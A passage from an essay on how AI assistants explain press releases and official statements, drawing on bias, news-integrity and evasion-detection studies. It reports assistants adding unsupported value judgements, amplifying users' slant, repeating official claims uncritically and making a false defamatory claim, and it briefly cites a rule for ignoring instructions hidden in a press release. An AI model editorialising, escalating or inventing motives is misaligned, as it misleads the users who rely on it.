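An assistant can apply the same method to the ministry's sentence by asking itself how it would answer if the user had written, "This is just routine wording, isn't it?" The sentence is the same in both cases, so if the assistant's estimate of the chance of a rise would fall sharply, the user's question is influencing the estimate.

The assistant does need to infer what the user wants. Hota and Jokinen (2025) found in *Implicature in Interaction* that people rated answers as more relevant when the model was prompted to consider what the user was implying. A worried tone may show that the user works in Harlow's consumer division and needs to know about job cuts, but it is not evidence of what Harlow's board intends.

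### Emotionally charged questions

Some users put the suspected motive into the question. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics from five political angles each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In one charged liberal prompt, the user asks why conservatives use "family values" as cover for taking away women's rights. In a charged conservative one, the user asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. Both users ask for an explanation of something they have only asserted.

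Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five kinds of bias. One was user escalation, in which the assistant repeats and amplifies the user's political stance. For example, a user might ask how "these crooks" plan to raise the fee, and the assistant might describe the ministry's "latest scam" in reply. The grader also penalised answers that dismissed the user's viewpoint, so an assistant could not score well by scolding people for being suspicious.

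OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. When bias appeared, it was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. The worst-scoring older models were o3, at 0.138, and GPT-4o, at 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

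OpenAI tested its own models and used one of them as the grader, which may have missed biases it shares with the models it graded. The company also left out answers that relied on web search, which assistants will often use to explain a new press release. Still, the results suggest that a user's tone affects an assistant's answers mainly when the tone is strong.

### Value judgements in answers about the news

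The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public service broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from the free versions of four assistants. One of their criteria was editorialisation, which the study defines as adding words that imply a point of view or value judgement absent from the cited source. The journalists checked for it only in answers that used or claimed to use their own organisation's reporting.

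| Assistant | Answers checked | Significant issues | Some issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 564 | 3% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 469 | 4% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 620 | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini | 568 | 11% | 18% |
| All four | 2,221 | 6% | 14% |

Some of the added judgements were cynical. Asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Perplexity wrote that he used "his own, politically motivated formula", although neither source it cited described it that way. Others were favourable. In an answer about climate change, ChatGPT referred to "positive steps", and a reviewer objected because people disagree about whether such measures are adequate. The 6 percent therefore includes unsupported judgements of every kind, so the share that attributed bad motives must be smaller.

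The broadcasters were judging how assistants had treated the broadcasters' own work, and they have an interest in the outcome. Rates of significant editorialisation ranged from 2 to 15 percent between organisations, which may be partly because some judged more strictly than others. The answers date from May and June 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current assistants editorialise.

Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) report in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a companion guide to the study, that assistants echoed the slant of the question "Is Trump starting a trade war?", though the reviewers had not set out to test leading questions. ChatGPT told Canada's French-language public broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian one that the main target was the European Union. The comparison is only suggestive because the answers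 came from different assistants.

### Effects on readers

Research on political journalism gives some idea of how cynical explanations might affect readers. Strategy-focused news presents politics as a contest and concentrates on who is gaining an advantage and why. A strategy-focused story about the fee would explain how ministers hope to avoid a row before an election, while an issue-focused story would explain what the fee pays for and whom a rise would affect.

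Cappella and Jamieson (1996), in *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism*, drew on four years of studies of news coverage. They found that small changes in a story's framing could affect its audience, and that framing it around strategy or conflict could activate cynicism about campaigns, policy and government.

A later experiment again found that strategic coverage made people more cynical about the issue in the story, but only those who were less engaged in politics and knew less about it. The coverage had minimal effect on their cynicism about politics in general.

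People who ask an assistant to explain a statement may often belong to the group that was affected, since many ask because they lack the background to interpret it themselves. But a chatbot's answer differs from a news story in that the user asked for it, can question it, and may have been suspicious before asking.

### The case for suspicion

Issuers do mislead people. Starbucks' announcement that its chief executive was "stepping down" is one example, and Jin and colleagues found that people are often not sceptical enough about what a sender withholds. A charitable assistant could make this worse, because press officers who learn that assistants read vague wording generously have a reason to write more of it.

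Assistants have passed on official claims too readily. Yezza and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. In another case, half of Gemini's sources for an answer about the chipmaker Nvidia came from Nvidia itself, and the reviewer thought the answer read much like a press release.

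One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. A Harlow employee who believes the company's reassuring wording may lose months of job-hunting, whereas preparing unnecessarily for redundancy takes only some time.

These are good reasons to check official statements carefully, but they do not show which statement is misleading or what it conceals. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments say 100 times that they have "no current plans" to raise a fee. Within a year, 30 of the fees go up, and in 10 of those cases ministers had decided on the rise before the statement. An assistant that always answers "They have decided to raise it" is wrong 90 times. Its record may look better because users will count all 30 rises as confirmation, including the 20 that ministers decided on later. Always answering "There is nothing to worry about" would mislead users in all 30 cases. The faithful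 answer is that a rise is possible and that about three in ten such statements have been followed by one within a year.

That answer is also enough for someone who would be hurt more by ignoring a real risk than by preparing unnecessarily. The Harlow employee can sensibly update a CV at a 30 percent risk of redundancy. The assistant does not have to inflate the risk to 90 percent to justify that, and doing so would mislead an employee who was deciding whether to resign.

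A company's rivals and a government's opponents can exploit an assistant's habits, just as issuers can. If the assistant reads every statement as a cover-up, they can rely on it to make their accusations for them. This habit also gives ministers less reason to be clear. A firm promise not to raise the fee limits what they can do later, and they gain little from making it if the assistant treats it as no more believable than "no current plans".

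An assistant therefore has to justify each suspicion separately. If the ministry's published budget assumed more income from the fee than current rates could produce, the assistant could reasonably tell the user that officials seem to expect a rise. The assistant would need more evidence to add that the ministry lied, namely that a plan for the rise already existed when the ministry issued its statement.

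## Writing the answer

A user sees the finished answer but not the reasoning behind it. Unless the answer gives the basis for each inference, the user can't tell a careful reading from a guess.

### The order of an answer

A workable order has four parts:

1. the plain meaning that matters most to the user
2. each inference, with the words or omissions that support it
3. the main rival reading
4. what would settle the question

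The first part of the answer doesn't have to follow the statement's order. Harlow's statement opens with its realignment, but most users will care more about the probable job cuts and the chief executive's departure. Some will read only the first two sentences, so any important qualification should appear there. The assistant should write "Harlow is probably cutting jobs" rather than "Harlow is cutting jobs", because those users would miss any doubt expressed three paragraphs later.

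The user has the statement and can check an inference against it if the assistant quotes the wording behind that inference. If the assistant points to "a number of roles will be affected", the user can find the phrase and look up how other companies have used it. The user can't do that if the assistant only says "Reading between the lines, cuts are coming".

The rival reading should be the best competing explanation of the same words. For Reyes, the rival reading is that she planned the move and the board has not yet chosen a successor. If the assistant lists six explanations, the user will struggle to see which two are serious. In the last part, the assistant tells the user where to look next, or that the true explanation may never become public, which is quite possible with Reyes.

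### When to search, ask or stop

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives general guidance on missing information. The model should first try to fill a gap from the conversation or from trusted outside sources, and ask the user only if it remains uncertain. Even then, it should usually attempt an answer and state its assumptions. For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in "Rochester", the model should assume they mean the city in New York and offer to cover any other Rochester, because asking first would waste the user's time.

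For the two invented statements, the assistant should search for Harlow's regulatory filing and the ministry's statement from last year. If it cannot search, it can tell the user to look for them.

Asking users about their situation makes sense when different users would need different answers. A Harlow employee, an investor and a student of business English all need the plain meaning, so the assistant can give that first and then ask whether the user works in the consumer division. It should ask before answering only if a wrong assumption could seriously harm the user, for example if the user wants to know whether to resign.

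Some statements have little subtext to explain. Suppose a library announces that it will close at 4 p.m. on Friday to repair the heating, and a user asks what this really means. A library with nothing to hide would write the same sentence, so the right answer is "It means what it says." The assistant can correct the assumption that there is a hidden meaning as it would any other. OpenAI revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

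### Quoting loaded words

An assistant can quote an issuer's loaded wording or paraphrase it. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) studied a version of this choice in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, which looks at how news summaries handle moral framing, or wording that presents an action as right or wrong. In one article, a journalist quoted campaign groups' harsh criticism of a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but readers would not learn how strongly the groups condemned it.

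Liscio and colleagues compared five prompts on 60 articles. One asked only for a summary, and another asked for a summary that preserved the article's moral framing. The other three also asked the model to keep as many morally loaded words as it could, using a list from the model itself, from a classifier trained on human annotations, or from human annotators. The table shows how many of the annotated words survived in summaries by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

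| Prompt | Loaded words kept, on average |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.85 |
| Request to preserve moral framing | 6.49 |
| Model's own list | 7.31 |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 |
| Human annotators' list | 10.02 |

Crowd workers then highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Summaries averaged 3.15 with the plain request and 3.33 with the human list, so keeping about 70 percent more loaded words improved the rating by only 0.18 points. The classifier's list did about as well as the human one. The model's own list did no better than the plain request, probably because models chose the words poorly. Their lists scored 22 to 24 out of 100 on F1, compared with 47 for the classifier's.

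Eight experts in media and communication also took part. Each rated five summaries of three articles and explained in writing why some were better than others. Liscio and colleagues report that the human evaluations revealed factors the automatic measures had missed, including whether a summary preserved quoted text and the risk that it would add moral framing to a neutral passage.

Both points apply to official statements, although the aim is different. A news summary is meant to preserve the journalist's framing, while an assistant explaining a press release has to show the user the company's framing without adopting it. A short quotation does this by preserving the wording and showing whose it is. The added moral framing is similar to the cynicism an assistant injects when it changes "Harlow announced" to "Harlow admitted".

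The assistant should quote a phrase when an inference depends on it or when people might dispute its meaning, and paraphrase the rest. Too many quotation marks look like sneering. By writing "Harlow's 'strategic' 'realignment' for 'growth'", the assistant tells the user what to think of the company without giving a reason.

### Euphemisms and evaluations

When an assistant replaces a euphemism, the plain wording should imply no more than the original phrase usually does. If Harlow says "roles will be affected", the assistant can fairly write "probably job cuts" but not "mass layoffs", because Harlow has given no number. Keeping the original phrase beside the replacement lets the user judge the translation.

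The assistant should attribute an evaluation to the issuer each time it appears, because readers may forget a single "according to the company" at the top of an answer by the third paragraph. Plain verbs such as "states" and "describes" are best, since "claims" suggests doubt.

### Words and numbers for confidence

Writers and readers often disagree about what a word like "probably" means. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described an early case in the essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, Kent's office warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official took this to mean a fairly low chance and was surprised to learn that Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

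One remedy is to publish a table that gives each word a numerical range, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In its table, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the IPCC's terms on volunteers in 2009 and found that people interpreted them as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the table. People came closer to the intended meaning when each sentence included both the word and its range.

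Phrases that imply similar probabilities can lead readers to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, gave people one of two descriptions of a medical treatment. People were much more likely to recommend it when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told its effect was "quite uncertain". An assistant makes the same kind of choice between "a rise remains possible" and "it is far from certain that the fee will rise". Writing "a rise is possible but less likely than not" draws attention to both outcomes.

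This research supports giving a number along with a word such as "probably", but the number must be based on evidence. The estimate of 67 percent for a forced exit at Harlow used invented figures, so an assistant could not offer it to a real user. If the assistant has found 40 comparable statements and 12 of the fees rose within a year, it can write "probably not within a year, since fees rose that soon after about three in ten similar statements". If it has no such count, it is more honest to write "probably" and give the reason than to write "70 percent".

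OpenAI was more restrictive in the October 2025 version of its rules, telling models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. This keeps answers to casual questions readable, but someone deciding whether to leave a job might reasonably want a percentage. The assistant can offer one if it has the data.

### Naming motives

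An assistant can often explain what a phrase does without guessing why anyone chose it. For example, it can say that the word "current" leaves room for a later rise, which the user can check by reading the sentence and which is usually all they need to know. Saying that ministers added "current" to keep their options open is a claim about several people's intentions, and a press officer may have added the word out of habit.

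If the user asks directly about motive, the assistant should answer, give the evidence for each possible motive, and distinguish the organization that issued the statement from the individuals in it.

Attributing a discreditable motive to an identifiable person also carries a legal risk. In a US defamation case, the plaintiff has to show that a statement conveyed a false fact, but adding "in my opinion" does not necessarily protect the speaker. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper column had suggested that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath. The US Supreme Court declined to create a separate constitutional exemption for opinion. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied.

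The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, says that an opinion can support a defamation claim only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. Disclosure matters because people who have the facts can decide for themselves whether the conclusion follows, while people who hear only the conclusion will assume that the speaker knows something they don't.

"I think the board fired Reyes for misconduct" implies inside knowledge. "Harlow named no successor and gave no reason, which makes me suspect that the board pushed her out" gives readers all the evidence for the suspicion, so they can see how thin it is. Stating the facts does not help if they are wrong or incomplete, as the court noted in *Milkovich*. If a later paragraph of the release had named a successor, the second sentence would also mislead.

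The law is less settled on how these rules apply to an assistant's own words. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings and the journalist's own checks had kept the journalist from believing the claim. Other countries have different rules, though in England the defence of honest opinion also requires speakers to indicate the basis for their opinion.

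### Three answers on Harlow

The first answer echoes the company's framing:

> Harlow Instruments is reshaping its business to focus on long-term growth. As part of this strategic realignment, some roles in the consumer division will be affected, which will allow the company to concentrate on its priorities. Dana Reyes will move from chief executive to an advisory role, giving Harlow continuity during the change. Overall, the company is preparing for its next stage.

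The second is cynical:

> This is a firing and mass layoffs presented as strategy. "Strategic realignment" means the consumer division has failed, and "affected" means people there are losing their jobs. The board has forced Reyes out and given her an advisory title to keep her quiet. Harlow is hiding the number of job cuts because it would scare investors. I expect more bad news soon.

The third is a faithful reading:

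> Harlow is probably cutting jobs in its consumer division, and Dana Reyes is leaving the post of chief executive. The job cuts are an inference from the statement that "roles" will be "affected". Companies often use that wording for redundancies, but it can also cover transfers and changed duties, and Harlow doesn't say how many roles are affected or when. Harlow also gives no reason for Reyes's move and names no successor, which makes it more likely that the board pushed her out. But she may have planned the move before the board had found a replacement, and the advisory role fits that slightly better. The word "transition" is little help in deciding, because companies use it for most departures. Harlow describes its aim as "long-term growth", but nothing in the announcement lets you test that. If Harlow is listed in the US, its 8-K filing may explain more about Reyes. If you work in the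 consumer division, your manager may be able to tell you whether your job is affected, or when you will know.

| Point | Echoing | Cynical | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | States it as fact | Calls it a disguise | Attributes it to Harlow |
| Jobs | Repeats "affected" | Asserts mass layoffs | Infers probable cuts and quotes the phrase |
| Reyes | Adds a benefit, continuity | Asserts a dismissal and a motive | Gives two readings, with evidence for each |
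| Missing facts | Leaves them out | Asserts that Harlow is hiding them | Lists them |
| Next step | None | Predicts bad news | Names a filing and a person to ask |

In the echoing answer, the assistant added a promise of continuity and a claim that the change would help Harlow concentrate on its priorities, neither of which came from the company. It apparently did so to make the sentences flow, but a user who has already read the release could easily take the additions for background knowledge.

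The cynical answer is more useful than the echoing one in one way, because the user at least learns that jobs will probably be cut, and a worried employee might prefer it. But it presents the probable cuts and the invented hush money with equal confidence, so the employee can't tell which is a sound inference and which is made up.

The faithful answer is the longest of the three, but because of its order, the assistant can shorten it by cutting from the end. The first sentence alone would be enough for someone reading on a phone, as long as it keeps the word "probably".

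### The ministry's sentence

The ministry's statement needs less explanation:

> The government isn't planning to raise the fee at the moment, but it hasn't promised to keep it where it is. The word "current" leaves room for a later rise. Ministers may be considering one, or they may not have looked at the question yet. It would help to check what the ministry said last year, because "current" matters more if it's new. The next budget may also show how much income the government expects from the fee.

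An echoing answer would stop after the first eleven words. A cynical one would replace the two possibilities with "They have already decided."

### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values around which the rules are now organised: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and OpenAI has retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

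Four principles in the October 2025 version bear directly on explaining statements:

- *No agenda.* The model must not steer users towards a goal of its own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints.
- *An objective default.* On sensitive topics it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source, and give each significant view space in proportion to its acceptance and evidence.
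- *Other viewpoints on request.* It should generally agree to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion.
- *Criticism of OpenAI.* If a user asks for a critique of the company for not open-sourcing all its models, the model should write one.

The new version keeps objectivity as the default. According to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that they would like it.

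Other rules in the 2025 version also give reasons to avoid both errors. The model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which is a reason to mention the probable job cuts. The factual part of an answer should not change with the phrasing of the question, so a suspicious user and a trusting one should get the same estimate of a fee rise. Quoted text has no authority by default, so the model should ignore any hidden instruction in a press release to summarise it favourably.

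These rules leave much of the task undecided. The 2025 version distinguishes factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions. Why Harlow chose its words is a factual question, but the reliable source a model would normally turn to is the company, which has an interest in the answer. The rule about proportion doesn't settle the question either, because most coverage in the hours after an announcement may repeat the company's account, making it widely accepted before anyone has tested it. The rule to avoid subjective terms doesn't specify how much evidence a model needs before it suggests that a board dismissed someone.

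In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. OpenAI was writing about the people who give the model instructions, but an assistant that privately decides what a ministry really wants would make a similar mistake.

No set of rules can make an explanation perfectly neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that a moderate position is still a position, and that taking no action favours whichever side is stronger. For a press release, that is usually the issuer, because the user has seen only its wording. A more realistic aim is to show the basis for each claim, so that users who reject a reading can see where they disagree.

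Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, with the reasons behind it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when the evidence conflicts with an official body's position. This is closer to what a faithful reading requires than a general call for objectivity, but Claude must still judge what the evidence supports.

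Published rules are also goals, which models do not always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully follow its Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Anyone who wants to know how an assistant explains press releases therefore has to test it on press releases.

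### Satirical and hostile readings

The assistant should write a satirical or hostile reading when a user asks for one, perhaps for a comedy sketch or to prepare for a debate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that style can adapt to hints in the conversation, but that only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity. A user who writes "Give me the most hostile reading of this" has given such an instruction, but the assistant should not infer one because a user calls ministers "crooks".

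A satirical answer could be:

> *Satire:* Harlow Instruments announced today that it will grow in the long term by employing fewer people in the short term. Dana Reyes will advise her successor as soon as somebody finds one.

The joke exaggerates, but it depends only on what Harlow announced and left out. Satire may also invent things. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks for fake government statistics for a satirical news article, and the model is right to supply them because the user does not expect them to be true. Other readers may not know they are fake, so the label should be in the text itself, where it is more likely to be copied with the rest.

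A hostile reading is different, because the user may repeat it as a serious argument. It can select and emphasise, but it should not make up facts:

> The case against Harlow is that it announced that jobs are at stake without saying how many, replaced its chief executive without saying why, and gave employees a slogan about growth when they needed dates and numbers.

"Replaced" is wrong because Harlow has not announced a replacement; "announced its chief executive's departure" would be correct. Small mistakes like this slip into one-sided writing, so the assistant should check a hostile reading as carefully as a neutral one. It can also add one sentence after the text, such as "This leaves out the possibility that Harlow has not settled the numbers yet." In *intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI similarly explains that its style controls change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the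 facts themselves.

### The objection that hedged answers are useless

A user who asks what a statement really means may be annoyed to learn that it probably means one thing but could mean another. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.3 Instant update in March 2026, it said that the model used fewer unnecessary caveats and that the changes reflected user feedback. But it also said it had reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so users evidently dislike unjustified certainty too.

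Some hedges deserve criticism because they are too vague. "This could mean many things, and only Harlow knows for sure" would be true of almost any press release. A useful hedge applies to one claim, shows which way the evidence leans and rules something out. The faithful answer does not hedge about Reyes leaving the top job, because Harlow announced it.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Giving these invented scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 shows when hedging pays. If a claim has a probability *p* of being right, the average scores are

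confident: 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4

hedged: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A confident answer scores higher than a hedged one only when *p* is above 0.75, and a hedged answer scores higher than silence when *p* is above 0.5. For a claim with a 67 percent chance of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.34 on average and a confident one 0.02. At 95 percent, the confident answer scores 1.70 and the hedged one only 0.90, so a model that hedges everything also loses points.

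The thresholds depend on the scores. If a confident mistake deserves a score below −4, as it might when an employee resigns because of it, the assistant needs to be more certain before it answers without a hedge. An employee can still act on a hedged answer, for example by asking a manager for dates before signing a new lease.

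## Building a test set from expert readings

To test an assistant's explanations, a researcher needs a set of statements and a record of what informed readers could infer from each one when it came out. The closest existing datasets record only whether a speaker answered a question. EvasionBench covers company managers on earnings calls, and CLARITY covers US presidents in interviews. Building them raised several problems that a test of subtext would share, including how many labels people can apply consistently and what to do when they disagree.

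### EvasionBench

Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, started with 22.7 million pairs of questions and answers from earnings calls between 2002 and 2022. They discarded short and badly transcribed pairs, then built a training set of 84,000 pairs and a test set of 1,000. Each answer has one of three labels:

- *Direct.* An analyst asks whether higher wages reduced staff turnover, and the manager says no and lists the measures that did.
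- *Intermediate.* An analyst asks about joint ventures and acquisitions, and the manager praises the company's balance sheet.
- *Fully evasive.* An analyst asks for a preview of new products, and the manager declines to give one.

Ma and colleagues first tried five levels, but annotators in a pilot study agreed too seldom, so they cut the scale to three.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, separately labelled each training answer. They disagreed on 3,645 answers, about 16 percent. For these, the same two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better, so GPT-5.2 decided the result whenever Opus and Gemini each voted for its own earlier label.

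The three judges favored different labels. On the disputed answers, Opus chose "direct" 53 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57 percent of the time, while Gemini chose "fully evasive" more often than the other two did. The order in which the judges saw the two labels also affected their votes. These are reasons not to let a model supply the correct answers in a test for cynicism, because its biases would become the standard.

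### What kappa measures

People labelled the EvasionBench test set. One person labelled all 1,000 answers, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. They agreed on 89.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. According to lecture notes from UMass, correcting for chance gives random answering a score of 0. Complete agreement scores 1, so the score shows how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards complete agreement.

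The 100 answers were balanced across the three labels. A second annotator who answered at random would therefore have matched about a third of them, whichever labels that person favoured. This gives

κ = (0.89 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.835

Ma and colleagues call this almost perfect agreement, following a common scale. But it is based on two annotators and 100 answers. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.74 to 0.93, and another pair might agree less. The figure also measures agreement only between people, so it does not show whether the models labelled the 84,000 training answers correctly.

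Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Suppose, with invented figures, that two annotators each call 80 percent of answers direct, 10 percent intermediate and 10 percent fully evasive. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66 percent, of the answers. The same 89 percent agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.68. A test set with many routine statements is therefore likely to have a lower kappa, so its builder should also publish the raw agreement.

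### Hedged answers in EvasionBench

Ma and colleagues used the training set to build a small classifier, Eva-4B. Its F1 score on the test set, averaged over the labels, was 84.9, compared with 84.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and 84.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 1,000 answers in the test set, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The classifier made 152 errors, and in 52 percent of them it labeled a direct answer intermediate, often because the manager had hedged. In one case an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the manager replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human annotator labeled this direct, but the classifier apparently treated the vague timing as evasion.

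The classifier also made the opposite mistake. When an analyst asked "how much" and the manager listed specific actions but gave no number, it tended to accept the answer as direct.

Five or six of the best models also got about a third of these 152 answers wrong. Some of those answers may be ambiguous, and others may be mistakes by the single annotator, which a reader can't rule out without more annotators.

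### CLARITY

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition called CLARITY, part of a yearly series of tests for language software. The data come from 287 interviews with US presidents that the White House published between 2006 and 2023. The competition has 3,448 training items, 308 public test items and 237 hidden ones.

Each item has one of three clarity levels and one of nine evasion types. An answer is ambivalent if it responds to the question but allows more than one interpretation. The table gives an invented answer of each type to the question "Will you raise the fee next year?"

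| Clarity level | Evasion type | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "No, we will not." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Next year's budget needs more income from it." |
| Ambivalent | General | "We always try to keep fees fair." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Not for pensioners." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The fee is high because of the last government." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Let me tell you about our new hospitals." |
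| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss that before the budget." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which fee do you mean?" |

Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the organisers had ChatGPT split each exchange into single questions, each paired with the matching part of the answer. Three annotators checked the splits against the full text and labelled each part separately. The organisers also planted altered versions to check that the annotators were reading the original interview.

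The organisers chose ordinary readers rather than experts as annotators, to reflect how the public hears an interview. They trained the annotators with worked examples, and a specialist in political discourse checked the results and settled ties.

One annotator labelled each training item, but all three labelled the test items. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine evasion types. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply, but disagreed much more often about whether a reply was clear or ambivalent.

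### The best scores and the usual mistakes

The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on evasion type, again measured by averaged F1. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) cites revised baselines of 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for evasion type, which TeleAI beat by 7 and 11 points. Only six of the 41 clarity entries scored above the 0.82 baseline. The first version of the organisers' overview gave a baseline of 0.68 for both tasks, which made the best evasion score look like no progress.

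TeleAI identified the evasion type first and derived the clarity level from it. Thomas and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the finer categories makes the broad judgement more reliable. The evidence is mixed, because *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same models and found little difference.

Most mistakes involve confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes a system that came second on clarity and analyses 76 errors by a version that ran on the open model GLM-4.7. That version labelled 42 ambivalent replies as clear and 22 clear replies as ambivalent, but confused clear replies with clear non-replies only twice.

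In *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Syed and Pedersen (2026) traced 36 of their system's 55 errors on the hidden test set to the boundary between clear and ambivalent answers. Their model tended to label an answer clear if it contained a concrete claim, even when the speaker then qualified it. It also tended to label a direct answer ambivalent if the speaker used tentative language.

These mistakes resemble echoed framing, when the model takes a vague answer at face value, and injected cynicism, when it treats ordinary caution as evasion. Kawada added a check for each. One was whether reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker had said, and the other was whether the first substantive sentence answered the question. GLM-4.7 did best with both checks, but adding the more sceptical check to the other lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 63 to 55 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 56 to 54.

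Tran and Dinh found that step-by-step reasoning could lead a model to read too much into vague language. When their best system misjudged a merely general answer, it labeled the answer implicit 29 percent of the time, inferring a specific message from a platitude.

### Accepting any annotator's label

According to SemEval's *CLARITY* competition website, a predicted evasion type counts as correct if it matches any of the three annotators' labels. This is sensible because each label is one person's honest reading, but it also makes answers easier to classify correctly when the annotators disagree.

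Stefan and Nisioi (2026), in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, measured this on the 308 public test items:

| Annotators' labels | Items | System matched the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 125 | 58% |
| Two the same | 150 | 32% |
| All different | 33 | No majority |

Under the any-annotator rule, the system was right on 59 percent of the 308 items, or about 182. Of those, 73 had unanimous labels and the other 109 were disputed. The system was therefore right on 60 percent of the 183 disputed items, which looked no harder than the items the annotators agreed on.

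A test of subtext should not use this rule, because an assistant could get full marks by always choosing the most suspicious expert's reading. If one expert out of five thought that Harlow's board had fired Reyes, the assistant could state the firing as fact without losing a point.

Sage and Greco kept all three labels and scored their systems against each annotator separately, then averaged the results. GPT-5.2 matched at least one annotator on 48 percent of items, but its average F1 was 0.36. The two measures are not directly comparable, but publishing both shows readers how much the results depend on the scoring rule.

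### What neither dataset records

EvasionBench and CLARITY label whether a speaker answered a question, but not what the speaker meant. In an example from the CLARITY paper, someone asks, "Have you seen my chocolates?" and is told that the children were in the room that morning. The correct label is "implicit". The dataset has no field for the inference that the children probably ate the chocolates. A model could choose the right label while concluding that the person answering ate them and was blaming the children.

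Both datasets also need a question, which a press release doesn't have. A test builder could supply the questions that an informed reader would ask, such as how many jobs Harlow will cut and who will succeed Reyes. Annotators could label whether the release answers them. Those labels would identify omissions, but the builder would still need a record of the inferences.

*Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (2023) suggests a form for that record, which is to write out a text's implicit content as separate statements in ordinary language. For the ministry's sentence, the list might begin:

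- The ministry has not ruled out a rise.
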